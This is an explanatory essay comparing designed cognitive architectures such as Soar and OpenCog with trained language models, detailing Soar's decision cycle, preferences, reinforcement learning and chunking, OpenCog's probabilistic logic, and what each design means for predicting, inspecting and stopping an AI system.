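# Cognitive architectures and learning-centred approaches to general intelligence, and what the choice means for control

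## Two approaches to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle, whereas a chess program or a spam filter handles only one. Researchers have tried to build it in two broad ways. One is to design a mind from parts. The designers decide what memories the machine will have, how it will choose its next action and how it will learn, and then supply it with knowledge. Soar, which Allen Newell and two of his students began around 1980, is among the best-known examples, and OpenCog, an open-source project from 2008, is more sprawling. The other way is to train a large, mostly uniform network of simple numerical units on enormous amounts of data until it can do things nobody programmed it to do. ChatGPT and its rivals came out of this work.

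The choice affects safety as well as engineering. A mind built from designed parts may be easier to predict, inspect, verify, correct or stop than a network whose inner workings nobody wrote. The obvious objection is that a designed mind would have to learn a great deal before it was generally intelligent, and might be just as opaque by then.

### The terms

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. He suggested it as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, who went on to start OpenCog. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib note in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that there is still no agreed formal definition. *A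 Definition of AGI* (2025) offers a workable informal one, that an AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits that standard into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores machines on each with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. A critical weakness of GPT-4 and GPT-5 was storing new long-term memories, whereas people who design a mind from parts make long-term memory one of the first components.

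A *cognitive architecture* is a fixed, task-independent design of memories and processes that stores, learns and applies an agent's knowledge. In *Cognitive Architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers compare it to the architecture of a building, which includes the foundation, roof and rooms but not the furniture. Similarly, a cognitive architecture includes the memories that hold an agent's beliefs, the form in which those beliefs are stored, and the processes that use and change them, but not the beliefs themselves.

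A cognitive architecture is much more specific than what programmers mean by software architecture. Langley (2017) notes in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* that its modules usually read and write the same memories, and that it comes with its own programming language, whose syntax reflects a theory of how minds work. The most common kind uses production rules, which are if-then units of knowledge that apply when their conditions match the contents of a short-term "working" memory. In each cycle, the system finds the rules that match, selects among them, and carries out their actions, and the next cycle starts from the results.

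A *learning-centred approach* builds a system mainly by training a general-purpose model on data or reward, rather than by designing its abilities by hand. The model is nearly always a trained network, which is a neural network whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters adjusted during training. A large language model is a trained network that first learned by predicting the next word in a very large body of text.

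Engineers also speak of the "architecture" of a neural network, but in a different sense. The transformer architecture, which nearly all large language models use, is a pattern of layers and connections. A few equations can describe it by specifying how numbers flow from input to output. A cognitive architecture specifies what each part is for, whereas the transformer has no designated goal store, planner or place for beliefs about the world, and engineers use much the same pattern for text, images and proteins. Some writers use the word more broadly. De los Riscos and colleagues, for example, treat an architecture as a statement of which modules exist and how they connect, leaving open the algorithms inside, so they can count reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) as one AGI architecture among several. In that sense every agent has an architecture, and the word no longer separates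 the two approaches.

### A fixed part and a changing part

The idea that makes the comparison possible is Newell's. He was one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and he complained that the sciences of the mind were producing "microtheories", each of which accounted for one regularity (how long it takes to move a pointer to a target, say, or why certain sentences trip readers up) with no guarantee that the accounts fitted together. A single mind produces all the regularities, so he wanted a single set of mechanisms underneath them. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, condense the idea into a formula:

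BEHAVIOUR = ARCHITECTURE × CONTENT

The multiplication sign is figurative and means that there is no behaviour if either factor is missing, just as a computer without software does nothing. Whether something counts as architecture or content depends on the level at which one looks. A word processor is content for the computer that runs it, but architecture for the book chapter that someone types into it.

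The fixed part of a system tells an observer less than one might think about what the system will do. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) explain that behaviour also depends on the goal, the task environment and the agent's knowledge. If an architecture did its job perfectly, they argue, one could predict a person's actions from what the person wants and knows, without considering the architecture. Its effects show only where it falls short, in slow reactions, memory errors and slips of the tongue. These effects are hard to see because the architecture is "so overlaid by the programs it executes". The paper is about psychology and computers, not the control of AGI, but the point applies there too. A person could know every line of Soar's source code and still have little idea what a particular Soar agent will do, because that depends on the agent's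 rules.

In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom (2025), one of Soar's original designers, distinguishes a fixed part from a changing part in both approaches. In a cognitive architecture, the fixed part consists of memories and mechanisms for learning and deciding, while the changing part consists of knowledge and skills, much of which people write by hand. In a language model, people fix the equations and the pattern of links, and training sets the parameter values, which can number in the trillions.

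The comparison depends on whether one looks at the designs alone or at the systems with their content. As designs, cognitive architectures have more kinds of memory, learning and reasoning, while networks are neat enough to write down as mathematics. When content is included, the positions reverse. The trained network has a far broader range than any single cognitive system, but the cognitive system is far easier to interpret, since its content consists largely of symbolic representations (discrete structures, such as rules, that a person can read) and the network's content is a mass of numbers. Rosenbloom suspects that this lack of order in the learned parameters contributes to language models' confident falsehoods and makes them hard to explain, and so hard to trust. This is one expert's judgement, without measurements, and part of it is dated. He faults pure language models for lacking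 deliberate reasoning, but developers now train their leading models to reason at length before answering, though the reversal does not depend on that criticism.

### From the General Problem Solver to deep learning

In the late 1950s Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the current state of a problem with the desired one and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Its novelty was that it kept the solving method separate from the description of the problem, so that one method could be used on many puzzles. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) traces Soar back to this work. Production systems followed in the 1970s and led to the two architectures that have dominated the field.

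ACT-R, the latest in a family of architectures that the psychologist John Anderson began in the late 1970s, is primarily a theory of human cognition. Its users try to reproduce human reaction times and error rates, and schools have used tutoring software that grew out of it. Soar's builders were more interested in building intelligent machines. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) wrote in *Soar* that the "ultimate goal" of such work is to lay the foundation for "a system capable of general intelligent behavior". The best-known Soar program, TacAir-Soar, acted as fighter pilots in simulated air battles for military training. Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog in 2008 on a different assumption, that general intelligence would need several different kinds of reasoning and learning working on one shared store of knowledge.

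Neural networks developed separately for most of this time. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how each parameter should change to reduce a network's error. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012. Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one trained model could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few examples in its input.

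The fullest census of the designed approach is Kotseruba and Tsotsos's *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016). They found 195 cognitive architectures in 17 sources and guessed that about 300 existed. They reviewed the 84 that had been implemented, applied in practice at least once and described in several peer-reviewed papers. Of these, 49 were still active. The field was therefore much wider than Soar and ACT-R, but few architectures aimed at AGI. The survey names seven that did: Soar, ACT-R, NARS, LIDA, SiMA, Sigma and CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog. Most of the others had narrower targets, such as attention, emotion or, in one case, the visual inspection of surfaces.

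Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out. DeepMind's models, they wrote, showed cognitive abilities in limited domains but did not amount to a unified model of intelligence, though they expected deep learning to play some part in later cognitive architectures. This was a fair description in 2016, and it shows how recently people building cognitive architectures could regard trained networks as components.

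In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to write down what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma (a newer architecture of Rosenbloom's) have in common. The result is now called the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as having a central working memory and two long-term memories, a procedural one for skills and a declarative one for facts. Both long-term memories hold symbolic structures with numbers attached. The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how the parts operate. It is not a program and does not have to be executable. It includes only what its supporters agree is necessary for humanlike cognition, and they have not yet agreed about emotion or about metacognition, a mind's monitoring of its own thinking.

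Bello and Bringsjord argue in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind* that the Common Model has a glaring omission and relies on a doubtful standard of evidence, since the whole case for it rests on convergence between architectures. The complaint about evidence has some force. Rosenbloom helped create both Soar and Sigma, so their agreement is hardly independent. But the model also has support from at least one outside test. Rosenbloom cites work by Andrea Stocco and colleagues in which the model predicted the connections between functional circuits in the human brain better than standard neuroscience models did. This result supports the Common Model as a sketch of human cognition, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine with this layout would become generally intelligent.

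### A difference of degree

The survey also shows that the usual labels work poorly. Researchers sort architectures into symbolic ones, "emergent" ones that resemble neural networks, and hybrids of the two, but only 34 of the 84 architectures had been labelled by their own builders. ACT-R and Soar both mix symbols with numbers, but ACT-R's builders call their architecture a hybrid and Soar's do not. Other surveys have grouped the two together, but not always in the same class. Kotseruba and Tsotsos ended up describing the hybrids, the largest group, as a continuum.

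Two questions place a system better than a label does. How much of its structure do people fix by hand? And how much of its content does it learn? The answers can vary independently, as some awkward cases show. These placements are rough judgements:

| System | Structure fixed by hand | Content learned |
|---|---|---|
| Soar with hand-written rules only | Much | Little |
| Soar with reinforcement learning on | Much | Some |
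| AlphaGo | Some | Nearly all |
| LeCun's 2022 design | Much | Nearly all |
| Language model with memory and tools | Varies | Most |
| Language model alone | Little | Nearly all |

For many years Soar kept all its long-term knowledge as rules. Its developers later added other memories and reinforcement learning. As Langley and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning adjusts numerical values attached to the rules that help choose the next action. A programmer might write a rule that proposes turning left at a certain kind of junction, and the agent then learns from experience how strongly to favour the turn. The memories and the decision cycle stay the same. Soar is still plainly a cognitive architecture, but reading its rules is no longer enough to explain its choices, which also depend on the learned values.

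AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines hand-written and learned parts in different proportions. Its programmers supplied the rules of Go and a procedure that searches a tree of possible continuations. One trained network proposes promising moves, which the search uses to decide which branches to follow. Another estimates who is winning, and the search combines these estimates with quick simulated games to score the branches. The program then plays the move it has explored most. Nearly all its judgement came from training, first on human games and then on games it played against itself, so it belongs with the learning-centred systems. It could not count as a cognitive architecture in any case, because its structure serves a single game.

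A design that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published in 2022 clearly combines the two approaches. It is a cognitive architecture with six modules: perception, a short-term memory, a model of the world, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that rates how bad a predicted outcome would be, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task at hand. Yet the modules would mostly be trained networks, and designers would permanently fix only the part of the cost module that supplies the machine's basic drives. The design was a proposal, not a working system, but it shows that someone can specify the structure of a mind in detail and leave almost all of the content to learning.

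The remaining case is the kind of system people now use most for long tasks, a language model with memory and tools. Fan and Lan (2026) write in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that the character of these agents depends more and more on the software around the model, which stores the agent's state, assembles what the model will read, runs the tools it calls and recovers from failures. Programmers write that software, while training produces the model. The earlier point about levels applies here. At the level of the transformer, the model's parameters are content learned in training, but at the level of the agent, the finished model is part of the fixed machinery, and the changing content is the notes, documents and instructions that pass through it.

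Agents differ in how much designed structure they have, and the names of their parts don't reliably show how much. Fan and Lan observe that a "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store or a library of skills. They compared ten older cognitive architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems, and found that the newer work had reproduced many of the older mechanisms, often by reinventing them. No second researcher had independently checked how they classified the systems, so the details are provisional. A model with only a search tool is still close to the learning-centred end, while a model inside a designed cycle of goals, memories and decisions is a hybrid, even if most of its competence comes from training.

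The question about structure concerns what people fix by hand, not how much structure a system has. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that trained language models develop a modular organisation, a feature they share with human cognition, although nobody designed it in. A trained network may therefore have real parts, but researchers have to discover them, whereas Soar's designers specified its parts themselves.

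In late 2026 the most capable AI systems are learning-centred, and they lead by a wide margin. Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog's successors remain research programmes, but similar ideas increasingly appear in the software that developers build around trained models.

### The question of control

The case for cognitive architectures now rests a good deal on control, since capability alone would leave little to argue about. Control here means that people can foresee what a system will do, read its internal states, prove things about it, repair it and stop it. Some supporters want more than intuition to back this case, and *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* is an attempt to bring mathematical checking to architectures like Soar and ACT-R.

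The formula that Newell's students wrote down suggests that the difficulty will lie in content. Designers know the architecture because they made it, but behaviour also depends on content, most of which a generally intelligent system would have to acquire for itself. A Soar agent that had learned millions of rules might be harder to predict than a small agent with hand-written rules, and a language model inside a strict hand-written program might be easier to stop than one running without such a program. This leaves open whether control comes from the structure that people fix, the content that people can read, or something outside the system, such as a switch it cannot reach.

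## How Soar decides and learns

The fixed part of Soar consists of its memories, a procedure for choosing the next action and a few ways of learning. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the design as of version 9.6, after some 40 years of work, and the manual for the current version, 9.6.5, gives the details. These details matter for control because some protections that seem to come from the architecture actually depend on a rule that somebody has to write.

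### The memories

Working memory holds the agent's current situation, including its sensor input, its goals and the results of its reasoning so far. It consists of small facts that each give an object, an attribute and a value, such as "B1 is a block" or "B1 is on top of T1". These facts link into a graph that a person can print and read. The programmer chooses the words in the graph. According to the Soar manual, the architecture attaches no meaning to them, and a program about blocks would run just as well if the programmer had called the blocks chandeliers. Anyone reading an agent's working memory therefore relies on the programmer's labels.

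Soar stores long-term knowledge in three other memories. Procedural memory contains the agent's skills as rules. Semantic memory contains facts, such as a map of a building or the meanings of words. Episodic memory contains snapshots of past situations, which Soar records at the end of each decision, so that a robot can look up where it last saw a tool.

Rules act automatically when they match, but a rule has to place a cue in working memory to retrieve anything from semantic or episodic memory. The cue is a partial description, such as "a room with a bin in it", and Soar returns the closest match. For semantic memory, the match also depends on how recently and how often the agent has used each item, and on what else is in working memory. An agent that has just been dealing with money will retrieve a different "bank" from one that is canoeing down a river. This usually helps, but predicting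 a retrieval requires knowing some of the agent's recent history as well as its facts.

Perception happens largely outside these symbolic memories. A spatial-visual system holds images or a three-dimensional model of the scene. The agent uses filters to extract symbolic information from it, such as whether one object is to the left of another, and rules can respond only to the information extracted.

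### The decision cycle

The production systems described earlier select among the rules that match. Soar fires all the matching rules in parallel and chooses between *operators*, which are actions the agent might take. An operator can be internal, like adding two numbers, or external, like driving forward. Separate rules propose, evaluate and apply an operator, so a programmer can add a rule that counts against an operator without changing the rule that proposes it.

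Each pass through the cycle has five phases:

1. Input. New data from the sensors and the long-term memories enter working memory.
2. Elaboration. Matching rules fire in waves until nothing new matches. Some draw inferences (that a cup is close enough to pick up, say), others propose operators, and others create *preferences* for or against the proposed operators. If a rule's conditions stop holding, Soar withdraws whatever the rule added.
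3. Selection. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator. If they do not settle the matter, the agent has reached an *impasse*.
4. Application. Rules for the chosen operator change working memory, or put a command for the motors in an output buffer. These changes stay after the rules stop matching.
5. Output. Soar sends the commands out, and the next cycle begins.

Laird estimates that real-time behaviour requires each cycle to take no more than about 50 milliseconds, and Soar stays within that limit even with millions of items in its long-term memories. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Soar's manual, gives as a design principle that decisions are "never precompiled into uninterruptible sequences". An agent halfway through a long plan still makes a new decision in every cycle. It also drops its current operator during the application phase if the preferences no longer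 favour that operator.

This lets people interrupt a Soar agent quickly, but it does not ensure that the agent will respond. Laird describes Soar agents as completely autonomous, with people controlling them only indirectly, through messages that enter working memory as input. Soar treats the word "stop" like any other input, so it has no effect unless a rule acts on it.

A developer at the console can intervene more directly, by halting the program or using Soar's *decide* command. The command can predict which operator Soar will select next, or force Soar to select any operator that a rule has proposed, regardless of the preferences. It can predict even a random choice, because it then sets the random-number generator so that Soar selects the predicted operator.

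### How preferences settle a choice

The selection procedure goes through the preferences in a set order and stops as soon as it has a winner or an impasse.

| Step | Preference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | A single required operator wins at once, unless a rule also prohibits it |
| 2 | Acceptable | Puts an operator on the list of candidates |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes a candidate |
| 4 | Reject | Removes a candidate |
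| 5 | Better or worse | Removes any candidate that is worse than another |
| 6 | Best | If any candidate is "best", removes those that are not |
| 7 | Worst | Removes the "worst" candidates if there are others |
| 8 | Indifferent, including numbers | Chooses among whatever is left |

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers in the last step, therefore affects a choice only when the other preferences have left more than one candidate. Laird considers this a safety advantage because programmers can write rules against known dangers from the start and use learning for the cases where they are unsure.

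Suppose a delivery robot can go forward fast, go forward slowly or turn, and has learned from experience to value these operators at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A programmer has also written a rule that rejects going fast when a person is near. Someone steps into the corridor, and the robot's perception puts that fact in working memory. All three operators become candidates at step 2, but step 4 removes the fast one, however high its value.

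Going slowly and turning both reach step 8. One of the selection policies that Soar offers there is the Boltzmann rule, which gives each remaining operator *a* the probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

where Q is the learned value, the sum runs over all the remaining operators, and T is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the robot goes slowly about 55% of the time, and at 0.1 about 88%. The programmer has to choose this setting with care. Soar's default temperature is 25, at which values this close together would hardly matter and the choice would be almost a coin toss. The Boltzmann rule is not the default policy either, although the manual recommends switching to it, or to a policy that mostly takes the highest value, when using reinforcement learning.

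Now suppose the camera misses the person. The fact never enters working memory, the rule never matches, and the fast option stays in.

| | Fast | Slow | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person seen, temperature 1 | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Person seen, temperature 0.1 | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Person missed, temperature 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| Person missed, temperature 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 1% |

(Because of rounding, the last two rows add up to 101%.) The lower temperature makes the robot more predictable in both situations, so when it misses the person it nearly always goes fast. The rule is correct and does what its author intended. Someone who read working memory afterwards would see a sensible decision for an empty corridor, and would need the camera footage to find the mistake.

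A more cautious programmer could reverse the rule so that it rejects going fast unless the sensors confirm that the way is clear. The robot would be slower, and a false "clear" reading would still allow the fast option, but failing to detect a person would no longer be enough to allow it.

Other rules can undo the protection even when perception works. If a second programmer adds a rule that *requires* going fast when the battery is nearly flat, the robot speeds past the person despite the rejection, because step 1 comes before step 4. If the first programmer had written "prohibit" instead of "reject", the two rules would have produced an impasse and the robot would have selected neither option. Either way, nobody can tell how strong the safety rule is by reading that rule alone.

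### Learning from reward

The numbers in the example come from reinforcement-learning rules. Each of these tests the situation and a proposed operator, and attaches a number to the operator. If several match, Soar adds their numbers together. The formula in Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* chapter is

Q(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₙφₙ(s, a)

where wᵢ is the number that rule *i* carries, and φᵢ is 1 if that rule matches situation *s* and operator *a*, and 0 if it does not.

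After the robot acts, Soar compares the value it had for the operator with what followed. In one of the two standard methods it offers, known as Sarsa, the change is

δ = α[r + γQ(next) − Q(now)]

Here r is the reward, Q(next) is the value of the operator the agent chooses next, α is the learning rate (0.3 by default) and γ is a discount on the future (0.9 by default). Suppose the robot goes slowly (value 0.6), receives a reward of 0.2 for getting nearer its destination, and then chooses to go slowly again (0.6). The value of going slowly rises by 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6) = 0.042, to 0.642. If two rules had supplied the original 0.6 between them, each would have gone up by 0.021. This one step raises the chance of going slowly rather than turning, at temperature 0.1, from 88% to about 92%.

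The fast option keeps its value of 0.9 because the robot did not choose it. While the safety rule works, the robot never goes fast near a person, so it never has the experience that would lower that value, which may come entirely from empty corridors. The written rule prevents the accident but also keeps the robot from learning why it should not go fast near people, which matters once perception fails.

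Programmers also write the rules that create rewards, because Soar has no built-in drives. For example, a rule might detect that the robot has picked up an object and place a reward in working memory. Soar adds up the rewards there in each cycle and keeps no record of which ones it has already counted. If the programmer forgets to remove the reward, the robot receives it again in every cycle for a single pick-up.

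A person can read any one of these rules, but there can be very many. In the manual's example of a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, an agent that can move in four directions would need four million rules to have a separate value for each move in each cell. Soar can create such rules as the agent encounters new situations, so nobody has to write them.

### Impasses and substates

An impasse arises when the agent's knowledge does not suffice to choose or carry out an operator. Laird lists three main types, one of which covers both ties and conflicts. The manual separates those two and adds a further type, for five in all:

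- No rule proposes an operator that survives (a "state no-change").
- Several operators remain and nothing distinguishes them (a tie).
- Preferences contradict each other, for example A is better than B and B is better than A (a conflict).
- Rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one (a constraint failure).
- The agent has selected an operator but cannot finish applying it at once (an "operator no-change").

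The last type is often harmless. A motor command may take several cycles to complete, or the operator may be abstract, such as "fetch the cup", so the agent has to carry it out through smaller steps.

Soar responds to any impasse by creating a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the agent tries to work out what is missing. The same decision cycle runs there, with its own proposals and preferences. The agent can plan by simulating each option, search its memories or ask a person. If it gets stuck again, it creates another substate below the first. Once a decision becomes possible at a higher level, Soar deletes the substate and everything in it except its results. A change in the world can also resolve the impasse. For example, if a robot is deliberating about which of several blocks to move and someone takes away all but one, there is no longer a tie, so Soar deletes the substate.

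Whether an agent deliberates or guesses depends on how its programmer wrote the preferences. The Soar tutorial starts with operators marked "indifferent", which makes Soar pick one at random. When learners remove the mark, the same program creates a substate and can begin to plan. Soar also treats a learned number as a mark of indifference. The delivery robot has a number for every option, so however poor those numbers are, it will always choose between going slowly and turning without deliberating.

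Substates can reach the outside world only through the *topstate*, the original workspace at the top of the stack. They can access semantic and episodic memory, but sensor data arrive in the topstate and motor commands leave from it. Laird explains that this lets reasoning in the topstate monitor everything that passes between the agent and the world. This is useful for controlling an agent, because even deeply nested planning has to send its commands through one known place.

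Soar provides a place to check motor commands, but it checks them only if a programmer has written rules to do so. A rule in a substate can put a motor command directly into the topstate's output buffer. In the manual's example agent, a rule two levels below the topstate does this to move a robot's gripper.

The robot's safety rule has a similar gap. Suppose the topstate has selected "deliver the parcel", and the robot chooses its speed in a substate. The substate has its own preferences, but the fact that a person is near is stored in the topstate. A rule that tests for the person and the proposed speed in the same state will not match, even though the camera has detected the person. The programmer has to write the rule so that it checks the topstate for the person.

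### Learning from its own reasoning

Chunking, the older of Soar's two ways of learning rules and values, turns the reasoning done in a substate into a new rule. The agent then does not need to repeat that reasoning when a similar situation comes up.

For example, a robot that has to reach the laboratory might be standing between two doors. Rules propose going through each door, but nothing compares them, so there is a tie. In the substate, the robot works out that the left door leads to a room one step from the laboratory and the right door to a room three steps away. Another rule compares these results and creates a preference for the left door in the topstate, which breaks the tie.

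Soar now traces back from that preference. The rule that created it matched two results, "1" and "3", which existed only in the substate, so Soar goes back to the rules that produced them. Those rules had matched facts in the topstate: the goal, the room behind each door and the distances on the map. The trace stops there, because these facts existed outside the substate, and they become the conditions of a new rule. In plain English it would be:

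If the goal is to reach room R, and door A leads to a room *m* steps from R, and door B leads to a room *n* steps from R, and *m* is less than *n*, then prefer A to B.

Soar has replaced the particular doors and distances with variables because the original rules had variables in those positions, and it has kept the comparison that decided the choice. The next time the robot faces such a choice, this one rule fires and there is no impasse. Older versions of Soar generalised much less. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter, an agent doing arithmetic learned 1,263 narrow rules under version 9.4 but only 8 general ones under version 9.6.

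Laird writes that the newer method ensures that chunks are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so a chunk built from a mistaken plan will repeat the mistake. The manual qualifies this claim by listing several ways a chunk can be wrong or apply too widely. If the robot had fetched the map from semantic memory directly into the substate, for example, Soar would have treated the distances as local details and left them out of the chunk's conditions, and the robot might then prefer the wrong door elsewhere. A similar problem arises when the reasoning relies on something being absent from the substate, because Soar has no general way to express why it is absent.

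By default, Soar also leaves out the preferences that guided choices inside the substate, and this omission affects safety more directly. If a rule in the substate rejected routes through a hospital ward, and the answer depended on that rejection, the chunk can lack the condition that made the answer right. Programmers can switch on a setting that includes these preferences, but this makes Soar somewhat slower.

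Soar does not learn a chunk when the reasoning behind it involved a random choice or learned values, because the same reasoning might produce a different result next time. Its explainer tool records how each chunk was formed and lets a developer go through the contributing rules one by one. Even so, the developers ship Soar with chunking switched off. An agent that uses chunking keeps adding to its own rules, which complicates any proof about its behaviour.

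### What Soar agents have done

The strongest demonstration of learning in Soar is Rosie, an agent in development since 2011 that learns new tasks from an instructor's explanations in restricted English. Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing puzzles. For each, it had to learn the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and any terms specific to that game, such as "captured". It generalises from a single teaching session, whereas a trained network would typically need many examples. Rosie has also controlled a robot arm and several mobile robots, and in simulation it learned to patrol a building and raise the alarm if it found a fire.

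Developers have used Soar on more than 20 real robots, and some agents have run for 30 days without a break. TacAir-Soar, the simulated fighter pilot, was still the largest Soar system when Laird wrote, with over 8,000 rules. In other work, Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items, so storage does not seem to limit what agents can do.

Laird also graded Soar on a list of capabilities that a humanlike agent should have. Most of the early items come from a list Newell drew up in 1990. Laird refers to 16 items, but his numbering skips the eighth, so there are only 15. He gave eight a "yes", including working in real time, planning and using many types of knowledge. Five were "partial", including language and learning, although Newell had given learning a "yes". The two marked "no" were a sense of self and a stock of common-sense knowledge.

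Laird, Soar's lead developer, assigned these grades, and a "yes" means only that some agents have shown the capability to a significant extent. He acknowledges that on a harsher reading many of the items would be at most "partial", because success on a few tasks does not show that a capability is broad enough for a general agent.

He thinks Soar agents most lack the ability to "bootstrap" themselves, starting from the architecture and some innate knowledge and becoming capable across a wide range of tasks. They do well on specific, well-defined tasks. Rosie goes further, but it cannot get very far without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts by itself. This weakens the case for Soar as a route to general intelligence. It also limits what we can learn about control from Soar's record, since nobody has yet had to control a Soar agent that had acquired most of its knowledge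 on its own.

Work on Soar has continued. Soar's *Publications* page lists 2025 projects on underwater navigation, factory assistance, drone teams and lane changing by autonomous cars. The lane-changing project combines Soar with deep reinforcement learning. James Boggs completed a dissertation on visual reasoning in Soar that year, and Robert Wray presented work on reinforcement-learning methods for continuous quantities at the project's annual workshop in May (Soar, 2025). Other groups have used language models to write Soar rules, or translated Soar agents into a form that verification software can check.

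Two recent papers on the list address problems like the delivery robot's. In 2025, Wray, Steven Jones and Laird wrote about what an agent needs in order to recognise and respond to events its designers did not foresee. In 2026, they published a paper on resolving conflicts between an agent's constraints, such as when one rule requires speed and another forbids it. None of the titles from these two years describes an agent that can build up its abilities without close human guidance, so Laird's 2022 verdict appears to stand.

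## How OpenCog combines several kinds of reasoning

When a Soar agent gets stuck, it runs the same decision cycle again in a substate. OpenCog's designers instead gave their system several different algorithms, including a probabilistic logic and a kind of simulated evolution, which all share one store of knowledge. When one algorithm gets stuck, it should be able to pass its unfinished work to another in a form the other can use. The designers call this *cognitive synergy*.

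Ben Goertzel came to this view partly because he disliked systems built from production rules. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he recalls finding them tedious, because people would have to write by hand all the knowledge that humanlike thinking requires. He also tried programs that organised themselves, but found it very hard to get them to do anything. His Webmind project of the late 1990s consisted of many software agents, each with its own functions. Its successor, Novamente, moved the knowledge into a single store and ran separate processes over it. Large parts of Novamente became OpenCog in 2008.

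### One store for everything

The shared store is the Atomspace, a graph whose nodes and links are both called *Atoms*. In an ordinary graph a link joins two nodes, but in the Atomspace it can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. OpenCog's developers call this structure a metagraph. For example, if Maria thinks the lift is broken, one link connects the lift to "broken" and another connects Maria to that link, so the store can represent her belief without treating it as true. Atoms can also carry numbers, such as how probable a statement is and how much attention it deserves.

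Soar has separate memories for skills, facts and past episodes, whereas the Atomspace holds facts, goals, actions and procedures together. The Atomspace has no separate working memory either. According to *OpenCog Hyperon*, an Atom is in working memory as long as its short-term importance is above a set threshold, so it can enter or leave working memory without being copied.

### Reasoning with probabilities

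OpenCog's logic, *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (PLN), works with statements that are only probably true, whereas a condition in a Soar rule either matches or does not. In PLN's simplest form, each link has a *strength*, an estimate of a probability, and a *confidence*, which reflects how much evidence supports that estimate.

Take a delivery robot that has to decide at lunchtime whether to go past the canteen. (The example and all its figures are invented.) Its Atomspace has no link between being near the canteen and being slow to cross, but it does have these four facts about lunchtime:

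- 80% of the corridors near the canteen are crowded.
- 90% of crowded corridors are slow.
- 50% of all corridors are crowded.
- 60% of all corridors are slow.

Call "near the canteen" A, "crowded" B and "slow" C. PLN's deduction rule estimates the missing strength as

s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

The first term covers the crowded corridors near the canteen and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The rest of the formula covers the uncrowded ones, and for these PLN calculates how often an uncrowded corridor is slow. Crowded, slow corridors make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all corridors. Since 0.60 of all corridors are slow, the other 0.15 must be slow but uncrowded. Half of all corridors are uncrowded, so 0.15/0.5, or 30%, of those are slow. This adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the answer is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

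The formula is ordinary probability theory plus the assumption that, once we know whether a corridor is crowded, being near the canteen makes no further difference to its speed. That assumption could easily be false. If kitchen staff park their trolleys in the quieter corridors near the canteen, and all of those are slow as a result, the true figure is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92. Nobody could discover this from the four facts, even by following every step of the calculation.

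Confidence indicates how firmly to hold the result. A strength of 0.78 might rest on ten observations or on thousands. Confidence is usually defined as n/(n + k), where n is the amount of evidence and k is a constant the designers choose. If k is 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5, and 190 give 0.95.

Confidence matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose the robot now makes ten trips past the canteen and only four are slow. In its simplest form, PLN's revision rule averages the old and new figures, weighted by the evidence for each. If the old figure of 0.78 carried as much weight as ten observations, it falls to 0.59, but if it carried as much as 190, it falls only to 0.76. A system that stored only strengths would have to treat both cases the same way. An inferred belief has no direct observations to count, so PLN has to estimate its confidence from that of the premises. *Paraconsistent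 Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020) lists among PLN's ingredients "heuristic formulas" for reasoning from inadequate information, and truth values more elaborate than a strength and a confidence.

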